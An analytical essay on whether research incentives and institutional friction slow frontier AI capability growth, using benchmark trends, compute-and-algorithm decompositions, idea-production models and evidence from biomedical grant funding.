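# Whether research incentives and institutional friction affect the pace of AI capability development

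## What the question asks and how capability pace is measured

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually measure how much the best systems have improved each year and extend that trend. The trend takes no explicit account of how people organise research, although AI researchers work in universities, public agencies and companies that all have rules about what earns a reward, who must approve a project and what staff may publish. A research incentive is a reward, such as publication, a grant, pay or promotion, that influences what researchers work on. Institutional friction is the time or effort that rules, approvals, reviews and internal politics add to research. The forecasting question is whether incentives and friction change capability pace, meaning how fast the best available AI systems improve on a stated measure, or whether competition between developers cancels their effect.

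The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, whoever built them. A rule that slows one laboratory therefore slows the frontier only if the next advance would have come from that laboratory or depended on its work.

### From an idea to a frontier system

Suppose a researcher thinks of a cheaper way to train language models. Before the idea can affect the most capable models, somebody has to choose to work on it, fund it, test it, get it approved and build it into a very large training run. The steps overlap, and a small team may skip some of them.

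| Step | Where incentives act | Where friction acts |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of topic | Papers, grants, promotion, product goals | Programme rules, a manager's consent |
| Funding and compute | Priorities of the funder or company | Grant applications, purchasing rules, queues for chips |
| Experiments | Credit for positive results | Approvals for data and security, checking of results |
| Internal approval | Standing within the company | Reviews, rival teams, committee dates |
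| Publication or secrecy | Citations against commercial advantage | Peer review, legal clearance |
| Large training run | The race for customers and investors | Safety conditions, pauses |
| Release | Revenue | Pre-release tests, limits on access |

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, shows the experimental step clearly. Volunteers cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes through 82 documented improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% speedup took roughly 16 hours of human work, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The interviews also showed that most of the time went into ideas that did not work. Friction at this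 step reduces the number of ideas people can try, and nobody knows beforehand which of the untried ideas would have worked.

Such speedups are algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

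A company can use a method in its own next model without publishing it, so the choice between a preprint (a paper posted publicly before or without peer review) and secrecy mainly determines how soon other developers can use the method too. When METR examined Anthropic's research in 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic describes the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

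Rules that delay or restrict a model's release can hold back the capabilities outsiders measure without holding back the frontier itself. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one model in July 2026 and that METR still counted it as unreleased in its report of 5 November. The model was part of the frontier throughout that time, and Anthropic could use it for research before customers had access. OpenAI likewise limits its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers.

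### The case that friction matters, and the case that it washes out

Those who expect a large effect argue that poor incentives and friction waste scarce research talent. Most research attempts fail, and few people are good at research. Rewards for safe, publishable work draw some of these people to the wrong problems, while reviews and bureaucracy take time from the rest. The loss may also compound, because AI systems now help to build their successors. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, which raises total research effort and so produces a still more capable model. A delay in one cycle therefore delays the next. Davidson leaves open how much a shortage of compute for experiments will limit the research effort gained from extra labour.

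The opposing case rests on competition and money. Several rich companies want the same result, so if one slows down, its researchers can leave and a rival can reach it first. These companies can also pay for parallel attempts at the same problem and hire people whose work universities undervalue. The lead changed again in late 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a scorecard that both companies cite, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

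Much of the disagreement depends on how many developers a friction affects. The competitive argument is strongest for company-specific friction, which delays one developer while its rivals continue and may overtake it. Shared friction, such as a law or a joint pause, delays all or most leading developers at once, so the argument loses its main basis, which is that an undelayed rival would take the lead.

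### Research output, capability and adoption

People who argue about "AI progress" often mean different things by it. Research output is the volume of papers, code and finished experiments. Capability is what the best systems can do. Adoption is how widely people and organisations use them.

Researchers' output can rise a great deal while capability rises much less. According to The Indian Express's report on METR's assessment, Anthropic employees who used the company's strongest internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast over the year from October 2025 as they had before. The first figure comes from informal polls and interviews about work with a recent model, while the second covers a whole year, so the ratio between them means little. But even if employees greatly overestimated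 their productivity, extra output from researchers seems to translate only partly into faster capability gains. Similarly, paperwork that takes up a tenth of researchers' time need not slow frontier progress by a tenth.

The view of AI as a "normal technology" is mostly about obstacles to adoption. As Big Think explains it, real-world frictions will keep AI from having a profound effect for a long time, however quickly the models improve. The article's main example is the United States government. Gallup found that 40% of Americans used AI at work, while Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, guessed that the share among government workers was just under 10%. A reader can accept this whole argument and still extend the capability trend unchanged, because none of it is evidence that the models themselves improve slowly. Slow adoption could slow capability development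 indirectly if weak sales left developers with less money for chips, but that is a claim about investment and needs its own evidence.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops distinguishing the best models once they answer nearly everything correctly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To be included, a model needs scores on at least four of the more than three dozen benchmarks in the pool. Epoch then estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together in one statistical fit. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Globaia notes that the zero point is arbitrary, that only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and that earlier scores can shift by a few points whenever Epoch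 refits the index.

Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, and gives a rate of 14 points a year, or a little under 1.2 points a month. In the accompanying table, the frontier rises from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

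The scores are too coarse to reveal a short delay. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to about five and a half months of progress at the current rate. The frontier score also rises in jumps. It gained only 0.3 points between early August and mid-November 2025, then about 8 points by early March 2026. Before attributing a flat stretch to a pause in development, researchers would have to rule out an ordinary gap between releases.

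The table also bears on the argument about competition. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen frontier records in that period, which makes the field look less competitive than talk of a race suggests, but the gap between released models can overstate how long a rival would have taken to reach the same level. In late April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost 6 points above the best model from any other company, a lead of about five months. Anthropic passed it less than seven weeks later.

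By late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved to the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's office, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The index is a good guide to how models will do on benchmarks, but a weaker one to how they will do on work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

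Some evidence also suggests that 14 or 15 points a year is now too low. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has run at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes models that the public has not seen. METR's overall judgement is that the pace has doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in spring 2026 with no lasting change of rate. For released systems across the industry, Epoch's figure remains the better baseline. The Anthropic result is a reason to put more probability on faster rates, but it covers one company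 and relies heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure has a more intuitive unit. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long a model can run unattended. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success. If *t* is the human time and *H* the horizon, the curve has the form

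success probability = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H* the probability is one half.

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent accounts put the doubling time near four months. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

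The 12-hour estimate had a wide interval, 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving few that could establish an upper limit on its ability. At a four-month doubling time, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. In May 2026, METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite.

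METR responded in November with a new evaluation, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models did much worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

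The growth rate of the time horizon is more robust than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the older analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that across 228 tasks and 26 models, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so part of an apparent change of pace may come from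 how the horizon is measured.

AI agents perform worse on real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents could complete rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. That is still less than half, months after METR measured a 12-hour horizon on its cleaner tasks. Naam concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend badly misleads about both the level and the growth of capability. His point about the level is strong. His point about growth is weaker, because OpenAI's success rate doubled in seven months and a few months of one company's data cannot settle the long-run rate.

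### One-time delay and rate reduction

A one-time delay is a friction that delays later results by a fixed period without changing the growth rate. For example, if every leading developer stopped training for 13 weeks and then resumed at the old speed, each later model would arrive 13 weeks late, whether it was due in the first year or the fifth.

A rate reduction is a friction that recurs or lowers productivity, so developers keep falling further behind where they would have been without it. For example, suppose a new approval adds 2 weeks to every 26-week development cycle, and developers can't fill the wait with other work. They would be about 4 weeks behind after one year and 19 weeks behind after five.

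Let *C*(*t*) be the capability that developers would have reached at time *t* without the friction. With a one-time delay of length *d*, capability at time *t* is *C*(*t* − *d*), and the lag stays at *d*. If friction instead reduces the rate by a share *r*, capability is *C*((1 − *r*)*t*), and the lag is *r* × *t*. In the example, *r* is 2/28, or about 7%, so the lag from the approval rule exceeds the lag from the 13-week halt after three and a half years.

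On Epoch's index, the halt reduces progress by about 3.5 points. The approval rule lowers the pace from 14 points a year to 13, a change no larger than the difference between Epoch's two published estimates of the trend. Friction of that size could last for years without being detectable in the data, so a steady trend is weak evidence that friction has no effect.

How a given friction affects the pace of development depends on what continues in the meantime. A review that runs while engineers prepare the next model may cause no delay. If new chips keep arriving during a halt, developers can make up some of the lost time afterwards, which shortens the lag.

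Lags in weeks or months have a further advantage over percentages of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so a claim such as "progress fell by a tenth" depends on the scale used. Stretching the scale does not change the date on which a model first passes a given score.

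## How to work out how much a friction can matter

How much a friction slows the frontier depends on whether it affects training compute or algorithms, the two factors of effective compute. Peer review, paperwork and internal politics slow the search for better algorithms but don't stop new chips from arriving.

Say that training compute grows 5x a year and algorithms improve 3x a year, so that effective compute grows 15x. Logarithms turn this multiplication into a sum and so give each factor a share of the growth:

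ln 15 = ln 5 + ln 3, or 2.71 = 1.61 + 1.10

Algorithms supply 1.10 of the 2.71, or 41%. A friction that cuts the logarithmic growth of algorithms by 20% lowers their yearly gain from 3x to 2.4x and slows the total by 20% of 41%, which is about 8%. If algorithms improve 6x a year, they supply 53% of the growth, and the same friction slows the total by about 10.5%. In general, if compute grows by a factor *c* and algorithms by a factor *a* each year, a friction that removes a share *f* of algorithmic growth slows the total by

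*f* × ln *a* / (ln *a* + ln *c*).

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so the slowdown is easy to convert into a lag. An 8% slowdown would put the frontier about one month behind after a year and five months behind after five years, if the friction keeps removing the same share of algorithmic growth. The index would rise by just under 13 points a year instead of 14.

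The two growth rates in the example may be a little high. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points for each unit of ln(compute). At that slope, 15-fold growth would add nearly 18 points a year, more than Epoch has measured. The slope may also be too steep, since the models with the most compute tend to be the newest and have the best algorithms. The 8% depends only on the ratio between the two logarithmic rates, so an error that inflates both by the same factor would not change it.

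### How fast compute and algorithms grow

Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4 to 5x a year since 2010 and warn that few figures exist for models released after 2024.

The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain. Anson Ho collects the published estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His own 2024 study with colleagues estimated 3x a year, with a 95% interval that now runs from 1.5x to 64x. A 2025 study estimated 6x, with intervals from 2x to 50x across families of models. Ho's current best guess is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. His guess includes gains from better algorithms, better data and post-training, which is the further training a model gets after its initial training on text.

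The intervals are so wide because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. One method is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute a model needs to reach it, which leaves only a few data points for each trend line. The other is to fit a single statistical model to compute, capability and release date. Ho's 2024 study did this on the assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. One critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that the error could have inflated the estimated growth rate as much as ninefold.

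Other estimates fall on both sides. A forecaster signing as Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, settled on 6.3x for software and 4.5x for compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher figure, but it measures something different, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers can reduce that compute by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which does not advance frontier capability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 forum post by a writer who admits to having no experience training language models, estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 probably total less than 10x, or about 30% a year. That estimate excludes better data and the transformer (the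 network design behind current language models).

The table keeps compute growth at 5x a year and applies the same 20% cut to each rate.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Basis | Share of total growth | Slowdown | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Core algorithm only, forum post | 14% | 3% | 0.3 months |
| 3x | Ho's 2024 study | 41% | 8% | 1.0 month |
| 6x | 2025 study | 53% | 10.5% | 1.3 months |
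| 10x | Ho's current guess | 59% | 12% | 1.4 months |
| 60x | Catch-up rate, MIRI | 72% | 14% | 1.7 months |

Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3x to 60x less than doubles the slowdown, which can never exceed the 20% that the friction removes from algorithmic growth. For a forecaster, estimating the size of that cut well is therefore usually more important than determining the rate of algorithmic progress.

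### Compute at the frontier

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured the share of compute directly. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their training compute and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the regression

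log-odds of the score = constant + *b* × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The period effect captures improvements that spread to everyone. The developer effect captures what a company does better than others, including methods it keeps secret. The remainder is what is specific to one model.

Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. At equal compute, models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). To get the same rise from compute alone, a developer would have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times as much compute. This is the paper's estimate of shared algorithmic progress.

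Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the differences in score and developer effects about 14%, while nearly half remained unexplained. Compute mattered far more for the best models. Mertens and colleagues attribute to compute 77% of the performance of Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of the data (with a score of 30.2%), and 88% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last period (84.6%).

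Those percentages describe how good each model was, but a forecast of pace depends on the change between models, which the paper also breaks down. In log-odds, compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer effects 0.3, while model-specific factors subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 used its compute inefficiently. Excluding model-specific factors, algorithms (shared progress and developer effects) supplied about a quarter of the gain, so a friction that removed 20% of their contribution would have slowed the frontier by about 5%.

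Even this probably understates the role of ideas. The comparison starts with Llama 2, a smaller open model that was behind GPT-4 in 2023, and ends with one of the largest proprietary models, so compute increases 5,000-fold in under two years. If compute had grown 5x a year, it would have increased about 14-fold between the midpoints of the two periods. With that growth, the 7.5-fold shared progress makes up 43% of the total, and the slowdown returns to almost 9%.

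The 7.5x estimate also has problems. In the regression table, all of the gain comes between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. Among the 122 models from major developers, the estimate falls to about 2.2x, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. The compute figures for the big proprietary models are an outsider's estimates, although compute still dominated when Mertens and colleagues left those models out.

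Ideas clearly matter more away from the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period. A friction on research would therefore delay models that need little compute more than it delays the best models.

### A few ideas that pay off at scale

If algorithms improve several-fold every year, we should be able to list the improvements. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to list those behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023.

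The first experiments were ablations, which undo one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same accuracy. In small transformers, most of the well-known refinements each reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. The gains also overlapped, so the measured advantage over the older design was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate estimates. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, the total gain at small scale stayed below 100-fold.

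Most of the rest came from improvements that are worth more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained a range of sizes of both transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. If prediction error falls with compute *C* as *C*^(−α) for the LSTM and as *C*^(−α′) for the transformer, with α′ the larger, then the transformer's advantage grows as *C*^(1 − α/α′). The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at one accuracy level and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding one.

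When extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers was 352x. Chinchilla scaling, which corrected an earlier rule that had led developers to build models too large for the amount of text they trained on, contributed another factor of 3.7. Everything else in the reconstruction contributed a factor of 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360x, and the first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

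The extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions extend to 10²³. The researchers ran no experiments on training data, considered no innovations after 2023, and acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. When they varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. The finding that a few changes dominate is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 88%.

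Compute and algorithms are therefore not as separate as the opening calculation assumes. Epoch AI gives two figures from these experiments for the transformer's advantage, 6.3x at 10¹⁵ operations and 26x at 3 × 10¹⁶, which imply that the advantage grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If that held at larger scales, compute growth of 5x a year would produce an apparent algorithmic gain of nearly 2x a year without any new ideas. In the 3x example, new ideas would then account for only 16% of total growth, and a friction that removed a fifth of them would slow the frontier by about 3%.

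Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also concludes that without more compute these past gains would have been much smaller. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work well at large scale because they expected more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

### When a friction hits the wrong idea

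If progress depends on a few rare ideas, the average delay is a poor measure of how much a friction slows it. A review that delays a hundred minor refinements by a month barely slows the frontier, but delaying the transformer would have slowed it a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over LSTMs at 2017 levels of compute was about 77x, equal to three years of compute growth at the 4.1x a year they use.

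Suppose that two ideas out of a hundred supply nearly all the gain, and that a funding rule delays two of the hundred, picked at random, by a year. There is a 96% chance that the rule delays neither important idea, so the frontier hardly changes. Otherwise, the frontier could be up to a year late. The average delay is at most half a month, but a forecast that used only this average would leave out the small chance of a serious delay.

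Once the missing idea arrives, developers can make up part of the delay by using chips they bought in the meantime, as they can after a halt in training. The more that later discoveries had to wait for that idea, the more of the lag remains.

The history of Chinchilla scaling suggests that competitors do not leave an error in place for long when fixing it is valuable. The faulty rule was published in 2020 and corrected in 2022. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs. The cost of experiments therefore seems to explain the delay more than any institutional obstacle does. The same problem arises with any idea that looks unimpressive in a small test, so a company that makes its researchers wait months for a large test could miss such an idea even if it approves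 small experiments instantly.

Data improvements weaken the argument from rare ideas. Ho thinks most measured software progress may come from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. The forum post also breaks down the roughly 600-fold fall in the cost of matching the 2019 model GPT-2, attributing 8x to better data, 6x to cheaper hardware, 5x to learning algorithms and 2.5x to engineering. These are rough guesses, but if they are about right, much of the progress comes from steady work by many people. An approval rule that slows all of them a little would then matter about as much as its average effect suggests.

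### Newer models and the growth of compute

Both studies have the oldest evidence on the parts of AI development that have changed most. Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the data did not include the compute used for that reasoning. When they added these models back, compute explained less of frontier progress, though it remained the largest factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute.

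Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If training compute did not grow at all, all progress would come from better algorithms and data, and slowing those improvements by 20% would slow the frontier by 20%. That is the extreme case, but Ho's observation suggests that 8% is more likely to be too low than too high.

Growth in compute also depends on executives and investors approving the spending and on local authorities allowing the data centres to be built. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Cunningham and colleagues, developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

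This kind of friction slows compute growth, which is the larger term in the first example. If it removes 20% of logarithmic compute growth, the total slows by 12%, or by about 17% if part of the algorithmic gain depends on scale as described above. Frictions on ideas can also slow compute growth later, if weaker models bring in less money for chips.

### Diminishing returns to research

So far the calculation has started from a cut in algorithmic growth. Frictions, however, usually take away research effort, and less effort does not reduce progress in proportion. Economists describe the link with an idea-production function. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones, the speed at which algorithms improve is

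d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β),

where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *R* is research effort, including people, AI systems and compute for experiments. The exponent λ is below 1 if teams working in parallel duplicate each other's work, an effect that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls "stepping-on-toes". A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve.

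If λ were 0.5, to pick a value purely for illustration, a friction that removes 20% of effort would at first reduce algorithmic growth by 1 − 0.8^0.5, or about 11%. With the 5x and 3x rates, the frontier would slow by a little over 4%, about half the figure in the opening example.

The slowdown fades over the following years, because the ideas that researchers missed remain available and are easier to find than the ones that would have come after them. If effort keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic growth returns to its old rate, and algorithmic efficiency settles at 0.8^(λ/β) times what it would have been without the slowdown. Cunningham and colleagues take λ/β to be about 1, because algorithms and research effort both seem to have grown about 3x a year. Algorithms would then end up 20% less efficient, a loss equal to about one month of growth in effective compute.

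The lag never grows beyond that month, whereas in the opening example the frontier falls another month behind every year. In this model, a friction that takes a constant share of effort ends up as a one-time delay. It lowers the rate of progress only if the share keeps rising, as when more approvals are required each year, or if the friction slows the growth of effort, for instance by limiting hiring.

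Davidson describes a feedback loop in which AI helps to build its successors. This loop enlarges the lag. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research productivity by 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%, which they consider generous because it relies on Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold speed-up. At 9%, the feedback multiplies the one-month lag by about 2.5, and near 15% the lag would keep growing.

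The 9% is only slightly below the model's threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If algorithms improve 10x a year instead of 3x and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls below 9%. If Ho's higher rate is right, it is therefore less certain that a constant friction ends up as a one-time delay.

### Whether researchers or compute limit experiments

The remaining step is to convert researchers' time into research effort, which depends on whether companies are short of people or of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one can replace the other. They collected 27 company-years of data on headcounts, wages, compute and chip rental prices, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They examined how compute per employee changed as compute became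 cheaper relative to wages.

The result is an elasticity of substitution. Above 1, compute and researchers can replace each other fairly easily. At 0, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. Whitfill and Wu first estimated 2.58. Testing an idea convincingly takes more compute as frontier models grow, and when they accounted for this, their estimate dropped to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

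Both figures are uncertain. With a different method for compute prices, the first falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which no longer suggests that substitution is easy. The second relies on the assumption that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the second figure, but Whitfill and Wu accept that it could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

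The two estimates imply very different losses from a friction that takes 20% of researchers' time. Salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models in a 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so effort would fall by only about 7% if companies had balanced their spending sensibly and could substitute compute for people. If people and compute are instead needed in fixed proportions, the loss depends on which is scarce. Effort falls by the full 20% if chips stand idle because there are too few people to design experiments, but it doesn't fall at all if researchers are already waiting for chips and can do the paperwork while they wait.

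Randomly assigning people and compute to research teams would settle the question, but it would be very expensive. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

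## How academic careers and grants steer AI research

The calculations so far treat friction as lost effort, but research incentives can also slow progress by leading able people to work on the wrong problems. In universities, the usual complaint is about "publish or perish", the expectation that researchers who publish too few papers will miss out on jobs, promotion and grants.

Universities and funders reward papers because they can count them at once, while it may take decades to find out whether a discovery mattered. A researcher who extends a known method can expect a publishable result fairly soon, but one who tries a new approach may work for years and publish one paper or none. Many researchers therefore choose the safe project, even if they would like their field to take more risks. The growing number of papers also makes new ideas harder to notice, because nobody can read more than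 a small part of the literature and people fall back on work that is already famous.

The best-known recent version of this argument is *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor. It describes a "production-progress paradox" in which the yearly number of scientific papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they collect, stayed constant or slowed. They expect AI tools to widen the gap by making papers easier to produce.

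They write about science in general and mention AI research only briefly, observing that some AI researchers now put their names to close to 100 papers a year while the perceived pace of progress seems mostly flat. That impression fits badly with Epoch's index, on which the frontier rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

The paradox is also compatible with a steady pace of progress. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that output per researcher has fallen in semiconductors, agriculture and medicine while the number of researchers has risen to compensate. Chips still improved for decades. A field can waste a growing share of its talent and still advance at its old rate as long as its funding and workforce keep growing, as they have in AI.

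### Longer grants

The evidence that better incentives produce more breakthroughs comes mainly from American biomedicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, pays for defined projects, typically for three to five years, and is strict about renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, funds people, usually for five years, lets them change direction, and is lenient at the first renewal.

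In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared 73 scientists appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom depended on NIH grants. HHMI had not chosen its scientists at random, so the economists gave more weight to prizewinners with similar records and compared how each group's output changed. They estimate that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse in citations than anything they had written before. Both increases would be expected if the appointments led scientists to take bigger risks.

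The study opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, whose NIH reviewers advised him in 1980 to drop a project on altering specific genes in mammalian cells. He spent most of his grant on it anyway. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. His case shows how a grant system can discourage an important idea.

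The 97% figure probably overstates what incentives alone can do. HHMI scientists had larger budgets, and per dollar they published no more papers than scientists with NIH money. HHMI's judges may also have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Their study measured citations among a small elite, and ordinary researchers might achieve less with the same freedom.

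In biology, a failed project with mice can use up most of a three-year grant. A small machine-learning experiment often takes only days, so a researcher can test a risky idea alongside safe work. HHMI's protection matters more for ideas that need a large training run before they show any promise, but few university groups can afford such a run under any kind of grant.

A rough calculation gives an upper limit for the effect on the frontier. If universities supply a fifth of the algorithmic progress that reaches frontier models (the real share is unknown) and HHMI-style funding doubled their contribution, algorithmic growth would rise by 20%. If algorithms supply 41% of total growth, as in the earlier example, the frontier would then advance about 8% faster, or just over 15 points a year on Epoch's index instead of 14.

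That gain would come late, because in the study the two groups' output began to diverge only four to five years after the appointments. A funder that changed its rules in 2026 should therefore expect little before 2030. The trend Epoch measured also already reflects present academic incentives, because researchers faced them throughout the period it covers. A forecaster who extends the trend should adjust it downward for these incentives only if they get worse.

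### Reviewers and novel proposals

The claim that grant reviewers dislike new ideas has better experimental support than most claims about research culture. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers, who each scored 15 proposals randomly chosen from 150, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or how others had scored it.

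The most novel fifth of the proposals received lower scores. Among the less novel ones, scores rose with novelty, so reviewers seem to want some originality but mark down large departures from existing work. An early version of the study, summarised in Innovation Growth Lab's *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, puts the average effect at 4.5 percentile points of rank per standard deviation of novelty.

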